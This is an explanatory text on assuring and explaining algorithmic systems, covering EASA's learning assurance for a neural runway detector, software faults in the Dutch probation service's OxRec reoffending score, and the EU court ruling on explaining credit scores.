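For conventional flight software, the standard DO-178C requires developers to trace requirements to code and code to requirements. A reviewer can find, for example, the lines that trigger a warning below 500 feet. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this tracing fails for neural networks because their behaviour comes from weights learned in training. The main difficulty is that nobody can identify which weights implement a given requirement. The paper also attributes the failure partly to a lack of determinism, but a network with fixed weights normally returns the same output for the same image.

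Learning assurance replaces the missing trace with evidence about how the developer produced the model. Engineers draw the conventional process as a V, running from requirements down to code and back up through tests. EASA's version is a W, because developers must also verify the data and the trained model before they turn the model into flight software. They must show where the data came from and who labelled them, that the test data are independent of the training data, and that the model generalises to cases it has not seen.

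Valentin and colleagues trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in an image. Its average error was 1.6 pixels on the training images and 4.4 on the test images, so it generalised imperfectly. Small errors matter because the runway looks tiny from a distance. Software can estimate the distance d from the runway's width in the image:

d = f × w / p

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, w the runway's real width and p its width in pixels. If a runway 5,556 metres away (three nautical miles) is 10 pixels wide in the image but the network measures 11, the aircraft appears to be about 500 metres closer than it is. Valentin and colleagues consider the network's median error of 1.9 pixels acceptable, but they also warn that errors above two pixels can put the estimated position out by hundreds of metres. Close to half of the test images were probably above that limit.

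Tests alone could never provide enough evidence for the most critical functions. The target in aviation is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by the 3/n rule used for driverless taxis would take three billion flight hours without a failure. Manufacturers therefore also need backups and checks that catch a model's errors in flight.

### Stating and covering the operating conditions

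Developers must define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the model is "specifically designed to function as intended". *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a runway detector. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a path that descends at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and is no more than 4 degrees off to the side. The domain also limits the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw, the angles that describe its orientation. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible in clear daylight.

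Only 64% of the 12,212 training images in a public dataset met the six numerical limits. The researchers discarded the rest, which left 7,868.

EASA suggests that developers divide the range of conditions into small cells and check the data in each. Dividing each of the six numbers into ten bands gives a million cells, and 7,868 images could fill less than 1% of them. Three bands give 729 cells, with about 11 images per cell on average, but each cell then combines quite different approaches. Adding haze, sun angle and runway surface would multiply the number of cells again. A developer can claim full coverage by choosing large enough cells, so the regulator has to judge whether the cell size makes sense.

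Counting images can also exaggerate the evidence. Dario and colleagues used 2,212 synthetic test images, but these showed only 79 runways. If a detector worked on all 79, its failure rate on other runways could still be as high as about 4% by the 3/n rule.

### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA's concept paper distinguishes two kinds of explainability. One is for engineers during development and investigators after a flight. The other is for the crew in flight, and EASA treats it as part of human factors, along with alerts and error handling.

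An engineer has weeks to find out whether a network relies on the runway's edges or on the colour of the surrounding fields. An investigator needs a record of what the network detected and what the crew saw. A pilot three nautical miles from the runway at 130 knots reaches it in about 80 seconds. A pilot busy with the landing would be even less likely than the doctors in Jabbour's experiment to spot a faulty model from a heat map. A useful explanation for the crew covers whether the guidance is available and, if not, why.

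EASA asks how alerts, explanations, override and training work together, and says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". This standard is higher than that of the British police forces, which cited human review without counting the errors it caught.

### Recording and safety assessment in service

EASA told Halldale that the proposal would require organisations to set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records for investigators and regulators. Continuous safety assessment means using these records to check whether the evidence behind the approval still holds. The indicators resemble the safety performance indicators for driverless cars. When an indicator shows a problem, the manufacturer may retrain the model, but only on the ground and through a documented change.

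Monitoring must also work during flight. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor. One checks the aircraft's position and angles against the stated limits. Another compares the image's brightness, saturation, complexity and number of edges with those of the training images. The last checks whether the network's internal values resemble those that accompanied correct detections.

One monitor is not enough. A fogged lens, for example, doesn't change the aircraft's position or angles, so only the other two monitors could detect it. But each monitor adds false alarms. Flagging the most extreme 1% of ordinary images on each of the four image properties could make the crew lose good guidance on up to 4% of those images. The researchers therefore measure how many errors a monitor removes, how many remain and how often it rejects a correct output.

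### A complete argument for a runway camera

An assurance case for a Level 1 camera system could use these parts as follows. All its numbers are illustrative.

A neural network finds the runway's corners in each image. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from these corners and the runway's known dimensions, and a display shows the pilots whether they are on the correct path. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a similar design, in which other components check the network's output for geometric consistency and compare it with satellite navigation and the airport's radio landing beams.

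The top claim is that the display misleads the crew without warning on at most one in 100,000 daylight approaches to 150 listed runways. Seven subclaims support it.

| Subclaim | Evidence before approval | What would defeat it in service | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance appears only in the stated conditions | 2,000 simulated approaches at and beyond the limits | Guidance stays on outside the limits once | Manufacturer disables the display in all aircraft until it has fixed the fault |
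| The data represent those conditions | At least 50 images in every cell | More than 5% of a month's images at one runway fall outside the training range | Operator takes the runway off the list; manufacturer collects new images |
| The network is wrong on at most one approach in 500 | 1,500 test approaches, ten per runway, with no errors | 30 errors in 10,000 approaches | Manufacturer withdraws the model and retrains it; EASA reviews the new version |
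| The checks catch at least 199 of every 200 errors | 600 planted errors, all caught | Two missed errors in 10,000 approaches | Manufacturer disables the display and reports to EASA |
| The runway data are current | A survey of all 150 runways | A change takes effect before the operator has loaded it | Operator takes the runway off the list that day |
| Crews respond correctly when guidance disappears | Simulator sessions with 60 crews | More than 2% take over five seconds to switch to another instrument | Operator retrains crews; manufacturer redesigns the alert |
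| The records are complete and someone reviews them | A three-month trial | More than 1% of approaches lack a record, or an alert waits over a week for review | Operator stops using the display until the records are in order |

The third and fourth subclaims produce the number in the top claim:

1/500 × 1/200 = 1/100,000

Both limits come from the 3/n rule, since 3/1,500 is 1/500 and 3/600 is 1/200. Each limit has a 5% chance of being too optimistic, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.

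The weakest step is assuming that the planted errors resemble real ones. If the checks miss one real error in 20, the display will mislead crews on one approach in 10,000, which is ten times the claimed limit, even though every test result stays the same. The manufacturer must therefore keep counting missed errors after approval.

The limits in the third column allow for chance. A network that is wrong on exactly one approach in 500 would make 30 or more errors in 10,000 approaches about 2% of the time. The average error rate can still be low when one runway's rate is high, and ten test approaches to a runway without an error rule out only rates above about 26% there. The operator therefore also drops any runway with three errors in 100 approaches.

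Before the flight, the crew learn which runways and conditions the system covers. During the approach, the display shows either the guidance or one of three messages: outside approved conditions, unusual image, or disagreement with other instruments. None of these messages explains how the network works. After any of them, the crew stop using the camera. If the message is about disagreement, the crew also compare the remaining instruments and abandon the approach if they cannot tell which is right.

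On every approach, the aircraft records its position, the corners the network found, the result of each check, what the display showed, the crew's response and the software version. It saves images from the 30 seconds before and after each alert, and from one in 20 approaches without an alert, chosen at random. Engineers need the random sample to study errors that no monitor flagged.

After landing, software compares the displayed position with one calculated from more precise satellite data. The true position is therefore known within hours for every approach, unlike the diagnoses used to check a sepsis alarm. Investigators can replay a single approach, and the manufacturer's engineers can look for patterns across thousands.

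The column for who must act keeps monitoring reports from going unused. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) makes the same distinction between monitoring, which describes how a system behaves, and assurance, which determines whether it may stay in use.

### Whether explanation methods are good enough

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives but gives no regulatory guidance on the tools that would meet them. Adequate tools for explanation may not exist. Valentin and colleagues accept that nobody can yet fully explain every decision of a deep neural network. If the pilots' association means that every part of a system's processing must be understandable, its position rules out neural networks in safety-critical functions. EASA is less strict, since its concept paper refers to "coping with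 limits to human comprehension".

Valentin and colleagues propose partial evidence instead. They broke down their runway network's internal values into 512 recurring patterns and measured how often each occurred in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. A pattern that is equally common in all four probably reflects something real, such as a runway edge, while one that occurs mainly in a single source probably reflects that source's colours or textures. They compare the four rates using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Rates of 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% give 0.07, while rates of 30%, 2%, 1% and 1% give about 1.5.

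They classed the half of the patterns with the lowest values as content and the rest as style. About 82% of the network's reliance was on content, which is some evidence that it had not simply learned the look of one image source. But a second network, which they had not first trained on other images, scored 80% even though its average error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first, so a good score does not show that a network is accurate. A misleading feature common to all four sources would also count as content.

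The researchers also built an in-flight monitor that checks for 34 of the patterns. It achieved an AUROC of 0.96 in distinguishing images with the runway from images without it. The experiment did not test whether the monitor can detect a more dangerous error, which is finding the runway but misplacing its corners.

These results suggest that engineers can check for some bad shortcuts but cannot certify a network by explanation alone. The argument for the runway camera does not require them to, because independent checks limit the harm from unexplained errors. The crew also receives a reason for each withdrawal that does not depend on interpreting the network.

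### Fixed models at changing airports

A model that cannot learn in service will not change its behaviour unnoticed. Britain's military aviation regulator also recommends that early systems use fixed models within defined operating conditions (MAA, 2025). However, the airports, weather and cameras that a fixed model has to work with still change.

Suppose an airport closes the first 300 metres of a runway for repairs but leaves the old markings in place. The image looks the same, but the correct landing point has moved, which is an example of concept drift. The display would guide the crew towards the closed section, yet every check of the camera system would pass. The network would find the old corners correctly, and the calculated position would match satellite navigation. The comparison after landing would also find no error, because the aircraft was where the display showed it.

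Only the subclaim about current runway data covers this case, and it depends on a notice from the airport rather than on camera images. Snow on the markings would be easier to detect because the images would look different. Freezing the model does not prevent all drift, but it makes the remaining drift easier to investigate because engineers know that the cause lies outside the model.

### One-sided evidence

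People who write an assurance case usually want approval, so they may look for evidence that supports it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that this encourages confirmation bias and that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports her concern. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

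Selectively reporting tests could mislead a regulator even if every reported number were true. A runway network that is wrong on one approach in 400 does not meet the claimed limit of one in 500, but it has about a 2% chance of completing 1,500 test approaches without an error. If the developer repeats the test ten times with new approaches, the chance of at least one error-free result is about 21%, and reporting only that result would make the network appear to meet the limit.

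Supporters of assurance cases can reply that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. A reviewer can ask how many tests the developer ran and whether the planted errors were realistic. The developer can register each test in advance and report every result, and the regulator can have independent engineers look for failures. Limits set before release also make it harder to explain away bad results.

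These measures work less well when a claim is missing. If nobody had thought of closed runway sections, the table would have had six rows and looked just as complete. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* similarly criticizes EASA's proposal and the draft industry standard for lacking a test of whether the document governing an AI system is complete. Reviewers can search accident reports and other manufacturers' records for missing hazards, but the regulator still has to be willing to refuse approval when they find one.

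## A reoffending score in the Dutch probation service

None of the seven subclaims in the runway example covers whether the software on the aircraft matches the model that passed the tests. The Dutch probation service had a mismatch of this kind for seven years. In 2018 it began using OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, to estimate how likely suspects and offenders were to commit another crime. OxRec is a short formula that anyone can look up in a scientific journal. But the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the service's software in 2025 and found that the software had never applied the formula correctly (*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026).

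### A weighted sum of thirteen answers

Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The Dutch version uses thirteen facts about a person: sex, age, length of detention, whether the current offence was violent, earlier violent offences, marital status, education, employment, income, neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. Each fact has a weight in the total. For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117.

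The software then converts the total into a probability. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, give the Dutch formula for the risk of any reoffending within two years:

risk = 1 − S^exp(k × L)

L is the sum of the person's weights plus a small fixed adjustment for an input that the Dutch version leaves out. S is the chance that someone with L = 0 will not reoffend within two years, and k shrinks all the weights to fit Dutch data. For people released from prison, S is 0.4450 and k is 0.8604. For people who have not been in prison, S is 0.5612 and k is 0.7741. When L is 0, the exponent is 1, so the risk is 1 − 0.4450 = 55.5% for someone released from prison and 1 − 0.5612 = 43.9% for someone who has not been in prison.

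A general risk below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and anything higher as high, so in this example the former prisoner falls in the high band and the other person in the medium band. OxRec also estimates the risk of a violent offence, for which the limits between bands are 10% and 30%.

### How the score reached the courts

Prosecutors and judges ask the probation service, a group of three organisations, for advice about a suspect or offender. A probation officer interviews the person, collects records and fills in a questionnaire about nine areas of life, such as housing, money and addiction. OxRec was the compulsory last step. The software copied OxRec's percentage and risk band into the report, then immediately prompted the officer for a final judgement. In 2023 and 2024, the service used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year.

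The advice can affect whether a suspect stays in custody before trial, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal memo of the Dutch justice ministry. It can also affect a sentence or an early release. The inspectorate found OxRec results in 97 published judgments, but Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments. The inspectorate did not study how far the score changed the advice or the sentences. It cites research by the university VU Amsterdam, which found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on officers' final judgement of general risk. For violent reoffending, the score had the most influence.

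### Three faults in the code

The most serious fault was that the software swapped the formulas for former prisoners and non-detained people. In the example above, the former prisoner would get 43.9% and drop from high to medium, while the non-detained person would get 55.5% and rise from medium to high.

The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as non-detained. For these people the two faults cancelled out. The software selected the non-detained formula but, because of the swap, applied the one for prisoners, which was correct for them. Repairing only the swap would have made their results wrong. The group was large, since 76% of the former prisoners in Fazel and colleagues' Dutch sample had served less than six months.

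The third fault was that the software gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 for general reoffending, instead of the published 0.571. This error would lower a former prisoner's risk from 44% to about 42%, whereas the swap would lower it to about 35%.

The inspectorate checked the program code, its version history and the design documents, and concluded that all three faults had been there since 2018.

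### Swedish weights for Dutch offenders

Even without these faults, OxRec would have been a poor fit for the Dutch probation service. Its weights come from data on people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Fazel (2016) presented the original model as an aid to decisions about release and called for tests in other populations and countries. The Dutch service also used it for people on probation and for suspects who had not been convicted.

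Before adopting OxRec, the service asked the tool's developers to test it on Dutch data. Fazel and colleagues followed 9,072 former prisoners and 6,329 people on probation for two years, starting in 2011 or 2012. For violent reoffending the AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 (according to the inspectorate) or 0.76 (according to the developers) in the Swedish data. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a slightly better result than the Dutch one, with an AUROC of 0.71. OxRec therefore ranks people moderately well outside Sweden.

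The original formula also predicted far too many offences, because 44% of the Dutch former prisoners reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the Swedish. The developers corrected this by choosing new values of S and k, but kept the Swedish weights in the same proportions.

Recalibration of this kind makes the predictions right on average. It cannot correct for inputs that are defined differently than in the training data, and the Dutch definitions differed for eleven of the thirteen. In Sweden, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also count voluntary work and looking after one's children, so the tool applies a weight learned from paid work to some people who have none. Fazel and colleagues accept that the changed definitions may have reduced accuracy.

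The Dutch version also drops two of the original inputs. The Dutch data did not record severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the formula treats everyone as free of it and underestimates the risk of people who have it. The service left out migration background because using it would conflict with the constitutional ban on discrimination. The formula gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners were migrants.

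The Swedish model's published formula gives migration background a negative weight (−0.1275 for general reoffending), so migrants received a slightly lower risk than otherwise identical people. Because all the weights were fitted together, this one may have offset some of what low income and a poor neighbourhood added to migrants' scores. Leaving it out without retraining the model removed any such offset.

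The inspectorate argues that the service should have retrained OxRec, either during the Dutch test or later with the data it had collected since 2018. Fazel and colleagues considered new weights unnecessary because the recalibrated predictions matched the total number of offences. But matching totals are weak evidence that the weights are right, because overestimates for one kind of person can cancel out underestimates for another.

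### How many results were wrong

The inspectorate compared the risk bands from the service's software with those from a correct version of OxRec.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Band too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Band too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These are shares of possible inputs and not of real people. Annex B of *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* explains that the inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and counted each one once. A combination that almost never occurs therefore affects the result as much as a common one. In a complete list, half of the entries have any given yes-or-no characteristic, so half would have severe mental illness, which affected 3% of the Swedish prisoners.

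The percentages also include the effect of dropping the two inputs, so they do not measure the software faults alone. But the justice ministry told parliament that software faults would have changed the band in about 21% of "cases", which readers could easily take to mean people.

The true share could be higher or lower, and it is unclear whether the predicted risk was usually too low or too high. In the simulation, the predicted general risk was too low for 75% of the combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and too high for the rest, by 6.2 points. But the swap lowered the predicted risk only for people detained for at least six months, and raised it for everyone who had not been detained. The Dutch sample had 1,962 people in the first group and 6,329 in the second. Results that were too high may therefore have been more common among real people than the inspectorate's figures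 suggest.

The service could find the real number by running its stored answers through the correct formula and counting the people whose band changes. The inspectorate did not investigate which actual cases were affected.

### What a yearly comparison could have found

The table shows what a calibration check of predicted against observed reoffending might have found among 10,000 people, grouped in roughly the same proportions as the Dutch sample. It assumes that former prisoners reoffend at the same rate however long they were detained, and the only faults it includes are the swap and the misclassified short detentions.

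| | People | Predicted | Observed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detained for six months or more | 1,300 | 35% | 44% | −9 |
| Detained for less than six months | 4,600 | 44% | 44% | 0 |
| Not detained | 4,100 | 35% | 28% | +7 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 39% | 37% | +2 |

The last row alone shows little cause for concern, because the errors in the other rows largely cancel out. Splitting the results by detention status exposes the problem. Among 4,100 people, chance would rarely move the observed rate by more than about 1.4 points, so a difference of seven points needs another explanation. Errors in opposite directions for the two groups would also have hinted at a swap.

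The check would have needed detention records from outside the software. The software grouped people with short detentions, for whom the predictions were correct, with people who had not been detained. In that combined group, the difference would have shrunk to about three points.

A yearly check of AUROC would probably have missed the swap, because within each group both formulas rank people in almost the same order.

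Two-year outcomes for people assessed in 2018 were complete by the end of 2020, apart from some slow court cases. The service could therefore have discovered the swap in about 2021, four years before the inspectorate did. The data existed. According to 1848.nl's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026), the justice ministry's research centre measures reoffending every two years, with separate figures for people leaving detention and people finishing community service or supervision. Someone would have had to link these records to individual OxRec scores, as Fazel and colleagues had done for their test.

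National averages would have been a poor substitute. EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026) reports that nearly half of former prisoners reoffend within two years, compared with about 34% of people after community service or supervision. Against that second figure, a wrong prediction of 35% for non-detained people would look almost perfect, although the error for long-term prisoners would still have been visible. The two sets of figures also cover different people, and the rate may have changed since 2012.

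The Dutch test had found reoffending rates of 44% for former prisoners and 28% for people on probation, yet the software would have given long-term prisoners and non-detained people about the same average risk. The service could have discovered this within the first few months, without waiting for outcomes, by listing the average prediction for each group.

### The published formula and the running code

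A published formula specifies what the software should calculate. The scores used in the courts came from the running code, which outsiders could not see. Critics could read the formula and object to its inputs, but they could not discover that the software used the wrong version. The Dutch test could not reveal this either, because the researchers calculated the scores with their own statistical software.

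A few test cases with known answers would have caught the main fault. For a non-detained person with L = 0, the correct result is 43.9%, but the service's software would have returned 55.5%. A second test with drug misuse would have exposed the wrong weight. A test with a three-month detention would have passed because two faults cancelled out, and would have failed only after someone repaired the swap. The tests therefore need to run again after every change. The inspectorate also recommends this, and found that the service had too few software tests to detect the errors.

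An explanation calculated from the running code might also have helped. It would have shown that a long detention lowered a person's predicted risk compared with no detention, which an experienced officer might have questioned. Although OxRec's formula was public, the software showed officers only the final percentages and bands, not the weights or which answers had contributed most to a high score.

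The service also uses three older scores, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Each score is a sum of whole points, and officers can see the points for every question. The inspectorate found no errors in how the software calculated them. That may be because whole points are easier to program and check, though three scores in one organisation are little evidence for this. A correctly calculated score can still be inaccurate, and there is no known test of STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007 on Dutch offenders.

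### What the case means for Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. One of her reasons is that people find it hard to combine a black box's score with what they know about a case, because they cannot tell which facts the score already takes into account. She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task.

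The OxRec case does not contradict any of this. The Dutch test did not compare OxRec with a more complicated model, so the AUROC of 0.68 does not show whether an interpretable model gives up accuracy. The service also did not rely on explanations made afterwards. The case supports Rudin in one respect, because the formula was short and public enough for the inspectorate to calculate the right answer for 2.9 million combinations and spot a wrong weight by reading the code. Nobody would spot a wrong weight by reading through the millions in a neural network.

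The case shows that people do not always check a model just because they can. A formula with thirteen inputs ran incorrectly for seven years, in tens of thousands of assessments a year. Simple formulas also carry a risk of transcription errors, because programmers often copy them by hand. A neural network is usually supplied as a file, and a computer can confirm in seconds that the copy is identical to the original.

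The people who use the score also need to be able to interpret it. Rudin's point about combining a score with other knowledge applied to the Dutch officers. An officer who knew that someone had recently stopped using drugs could not see how much the drug question had added to that person's score, and so could not judge how far to depart from the score.

The inspectorate also found that no single person or body was in charge of using and maintaining the algorithms, and that the three organisations did not retest them periodically. In 2019 Fazel and colleagues reported that a further Dutch test, on new cases and with better-matched definitions, was under way. Whatever happened to that test, the service had no plans for regular retesting at the time of the inspection.

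### Neighbourhood and income

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. Some Dutch neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background, so a person's address can indicate their ethnicity even if the formula does not include it. The probation service replied that OxRec contains no ethnic variables, and the minister responsible that the score reflects social and economic status. The inspectorate points out that neither explained why the neighbourhood score would not also stand in for ethnicity.

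The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both the neighbourhood score and income level as likely substitutes for race or nationality. It accepts such variables only if the organisation using them monitors quality continuously and shows that they substantially improve the predictions, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The inspectorate concluded that the service met none of these conditions and that its use of the two variables was therefore prohibited.

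The service had weakened its own defence of OxRec by arguing that the neighbourhood score changes the predicted risk by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. If that is right, the harm to any one person is usually small, but so is the gain in accuracy that would have to justify it. Nobody has published a comparable figure for income.

The two variables do correlate with reoffending, which is a reason to keep them. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a set of written answers to parliament, the state secretary for justice agrees that ignoring such factors could make predictions less realistic. The government will remove a variable only if it leads to an unjustified distinction between people. That test is reasonable, but applying it requires comparing OxRec's accuracy and errors with and without the two variables. The service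 had not made this comparison in the five years after Van Dijck's warning, and the inspectorate did not measure whether migrants received scores that were too high.

### Training that favoured the score

Official policy was that OxRec supports an officer's judgement and does not replace it. Officers could depart from the score if they gave reasons. But a training podcast told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin, and that they should not simply disregard OxRec.

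The podcast also suggested that when OxRec gives a low risk and the officer thinks the risk is medium, the officer should check whether the percentage is one or two points below the medium band and adjust their professional judgement accordingly. This advice treats the score as far more precise than it was, since the average error in the inspectorate's simulation of general reoffending was about five points.

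The inspectorate interviewed five officers. Some said OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, that it left them with less to think through and justify, or that it could settle doubtful cases. Others said they still had to justify their judgement in full and could depart from the score.

Officers' final judgements matched the score in 78% of cases. Two sound assessments of the same person should often agree, so this alone does not show that officers deferred to the score. They saw it just before giving their final judgement, so it is impossible to tell whether they did. If the software had asked for their own estimate first, as in the proposal for measuring over-reliance among doctors, the service would know how often the score changed their minds and could also have tested the claim about the coin.

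### The pause and the dispute over the AI Act

The inspectorate informed the heads of the three organisations in July 2025. It advised them to repair the faults as soon as possible and to suspend OxRec if they could not do so quickly. According to the formal response by the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the service repaired the swap in the autumn of 2025 and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The ministry does not say whether the service fixed the misclassification of short detentions at the same time as the swap. If it did not, people with short detentions, whose scores had been correct before the repair, would have received wrong ones until the pause.

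At the usual rate, the service would have used OxRec about 25,000 times between July and the pause. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary defends the delay, saying the service first had to prepare new working methods to maintain the quality of its advice. Officers now rely on the questionnaire and their own judgement, and a colleague checks the result. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the training podcast's claim that officers did no better than a coin toss without OxRec. If that were true, a second officer would add little.

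The government regrets the errors but believes it is impossible to tell whether they changed any advice, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement. When a member of parliament asked whether anyone had demonstrably received a heavier sentence because of an algorithm, Van Bruggen answered no. That answer offers little reassurance, because the government had already concluded that such an effect could not be traced. The service could still recalculate the scores and identify the people whose risk band was too high. Their lawyers could then examine the court files.

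The service and the inspectorate also disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies. The service argued that OxRec is not an AI system because it does not keep learning. The inspectorate replies that the Act's definition does not require a system to adapt after release. It considers OxRec an AI system because a computer derived the weights from data on prisoners, labelled by whether they had reoffended. By the same reasoning, the three scores for sexual offences are not AI, because people devised their scoring rules. The legal status of a simple sum can thus depend on how its weights were set, even if users would notice no difference.

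The inspectorate's reading of the definition is stronger because the optional wording leaves little room for the service's objection. The inspectorate classes OxRec as a high-risk system, and most of the Act's duties for it would apply from August 2030 because it was already in use. OxRec resembles, at first sight, a practice that the Act bans, which is predicting crime purely from a profile of a person. The inspectorate considers OxRec exempt from the ban because an officer makes the final assessment, partly on other grounds. Urging officers during training to follow the score weakens that argument.

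The ministry has not settled the question and says the service is examining it. The service wants to use OxRec again once it has verified all the software, assessed the privacy risks and investigated the two disputed variables. In March 2026 the state secretary expected to update parliament on progress in the autumn. In early December it was still unclear whether the service had completed the repairs or when it would start using OxRec again.

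## The European right to have a credit score explained

OxRec's formula is published in a journal, but credit agencies usually keep theirs secret, so a person with a bad score has to ask how the agency arrived at it. The European Union's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to an answer. A case about an Austrian phone contract settled much of what that answer must contain.

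### A contract for ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit check by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because the information was a trade secret.

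Dun & Bradstreet had told CK her score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but the company sent her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, considered that the company had met its duty.

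CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which suspected that the company's information was untrue. The information Dun & Bradstreet had given her indicated very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that CK needed: the personal data used, the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value, such as an age band. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answers.

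Disclosing all this could reveal a trade secret and other people's data, so the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, how detailed the information must be, whether CK must be able to verify it and use it to contest the refusal, and who decides on disclosure if a company claims secrecy. It also asked whether Austria could keep a law that generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret.

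### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR guarantees this information at least for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A credit agency could object that it only supplies a number and that its client makes the decision. In December 2022 the Court suspended CK's case until it had ruled on another case, which involved the German credit agency SCHUFA.

A year later, in its SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the agency's client "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract, as Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports. Otherwise people could have been left without an explanation, because the client making the decision did not know the formula and the agency that knew it made no decision. The ruling did not settle how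 much the agency has to explain.

### What the company must explain

The Court answered the Vienna questions on 27 February 2025. It held that CK can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and easily accessible form. The explanation's main purpose is to let her use two other GDPR rights: to give her point of view on an automated decision and to contest it.

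A company does not meet this standard by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand either. But it cannot avoid explaining a model because the model is complicated. The Court suggested that in a case like CK's, it could be enough to tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at the poor rating that led to the refusal, and why that rating differed from the good one it had reported to CK. However, the Court gave CK no way to test the explanation herself. A different part of Article 15 lets her check whether the company holds the right data about her, but correct data do not prove that the company has described its calculation truthfully.

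If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. EU law requires a case-by-case decision, so Austria could not exclude access as a general rule.

The ruling did not require Dun & Bradstreet to show that its scores predict who pays their bills. The Bridges ruling, by contrast, made a police force responsible for finding out whether its software was biased.

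### How far the right reaches

The Court of Justice leaves the Vienna court to decide the dispute. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the Vienna court must follow the ruling, which also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) discusses Austrian, German and Dutch cases from 2023 and 2024, before the Court of Justice's ruling. Courts generally let companies withhold source code and exact parameters, and did not expect customers to be able to recalculate their own scores, which is compatible with the ruling. But the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court also held that companies need to disclose only how much each factor counts across all customers. This is probably no longer enough, because the Court of Justice held that the right covers the individual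 result. A customer who learns that income makes up half of the overall weight still does not know whether income led to their refusal.

Scholars used to disagree about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's non-binding introductory text. But Selbst and Powles argued in 2017 that the binding rights together require explanation in practice, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. The ruling largely settles this for fully automated decisions, and the debate is now about what a useful explanation contains.

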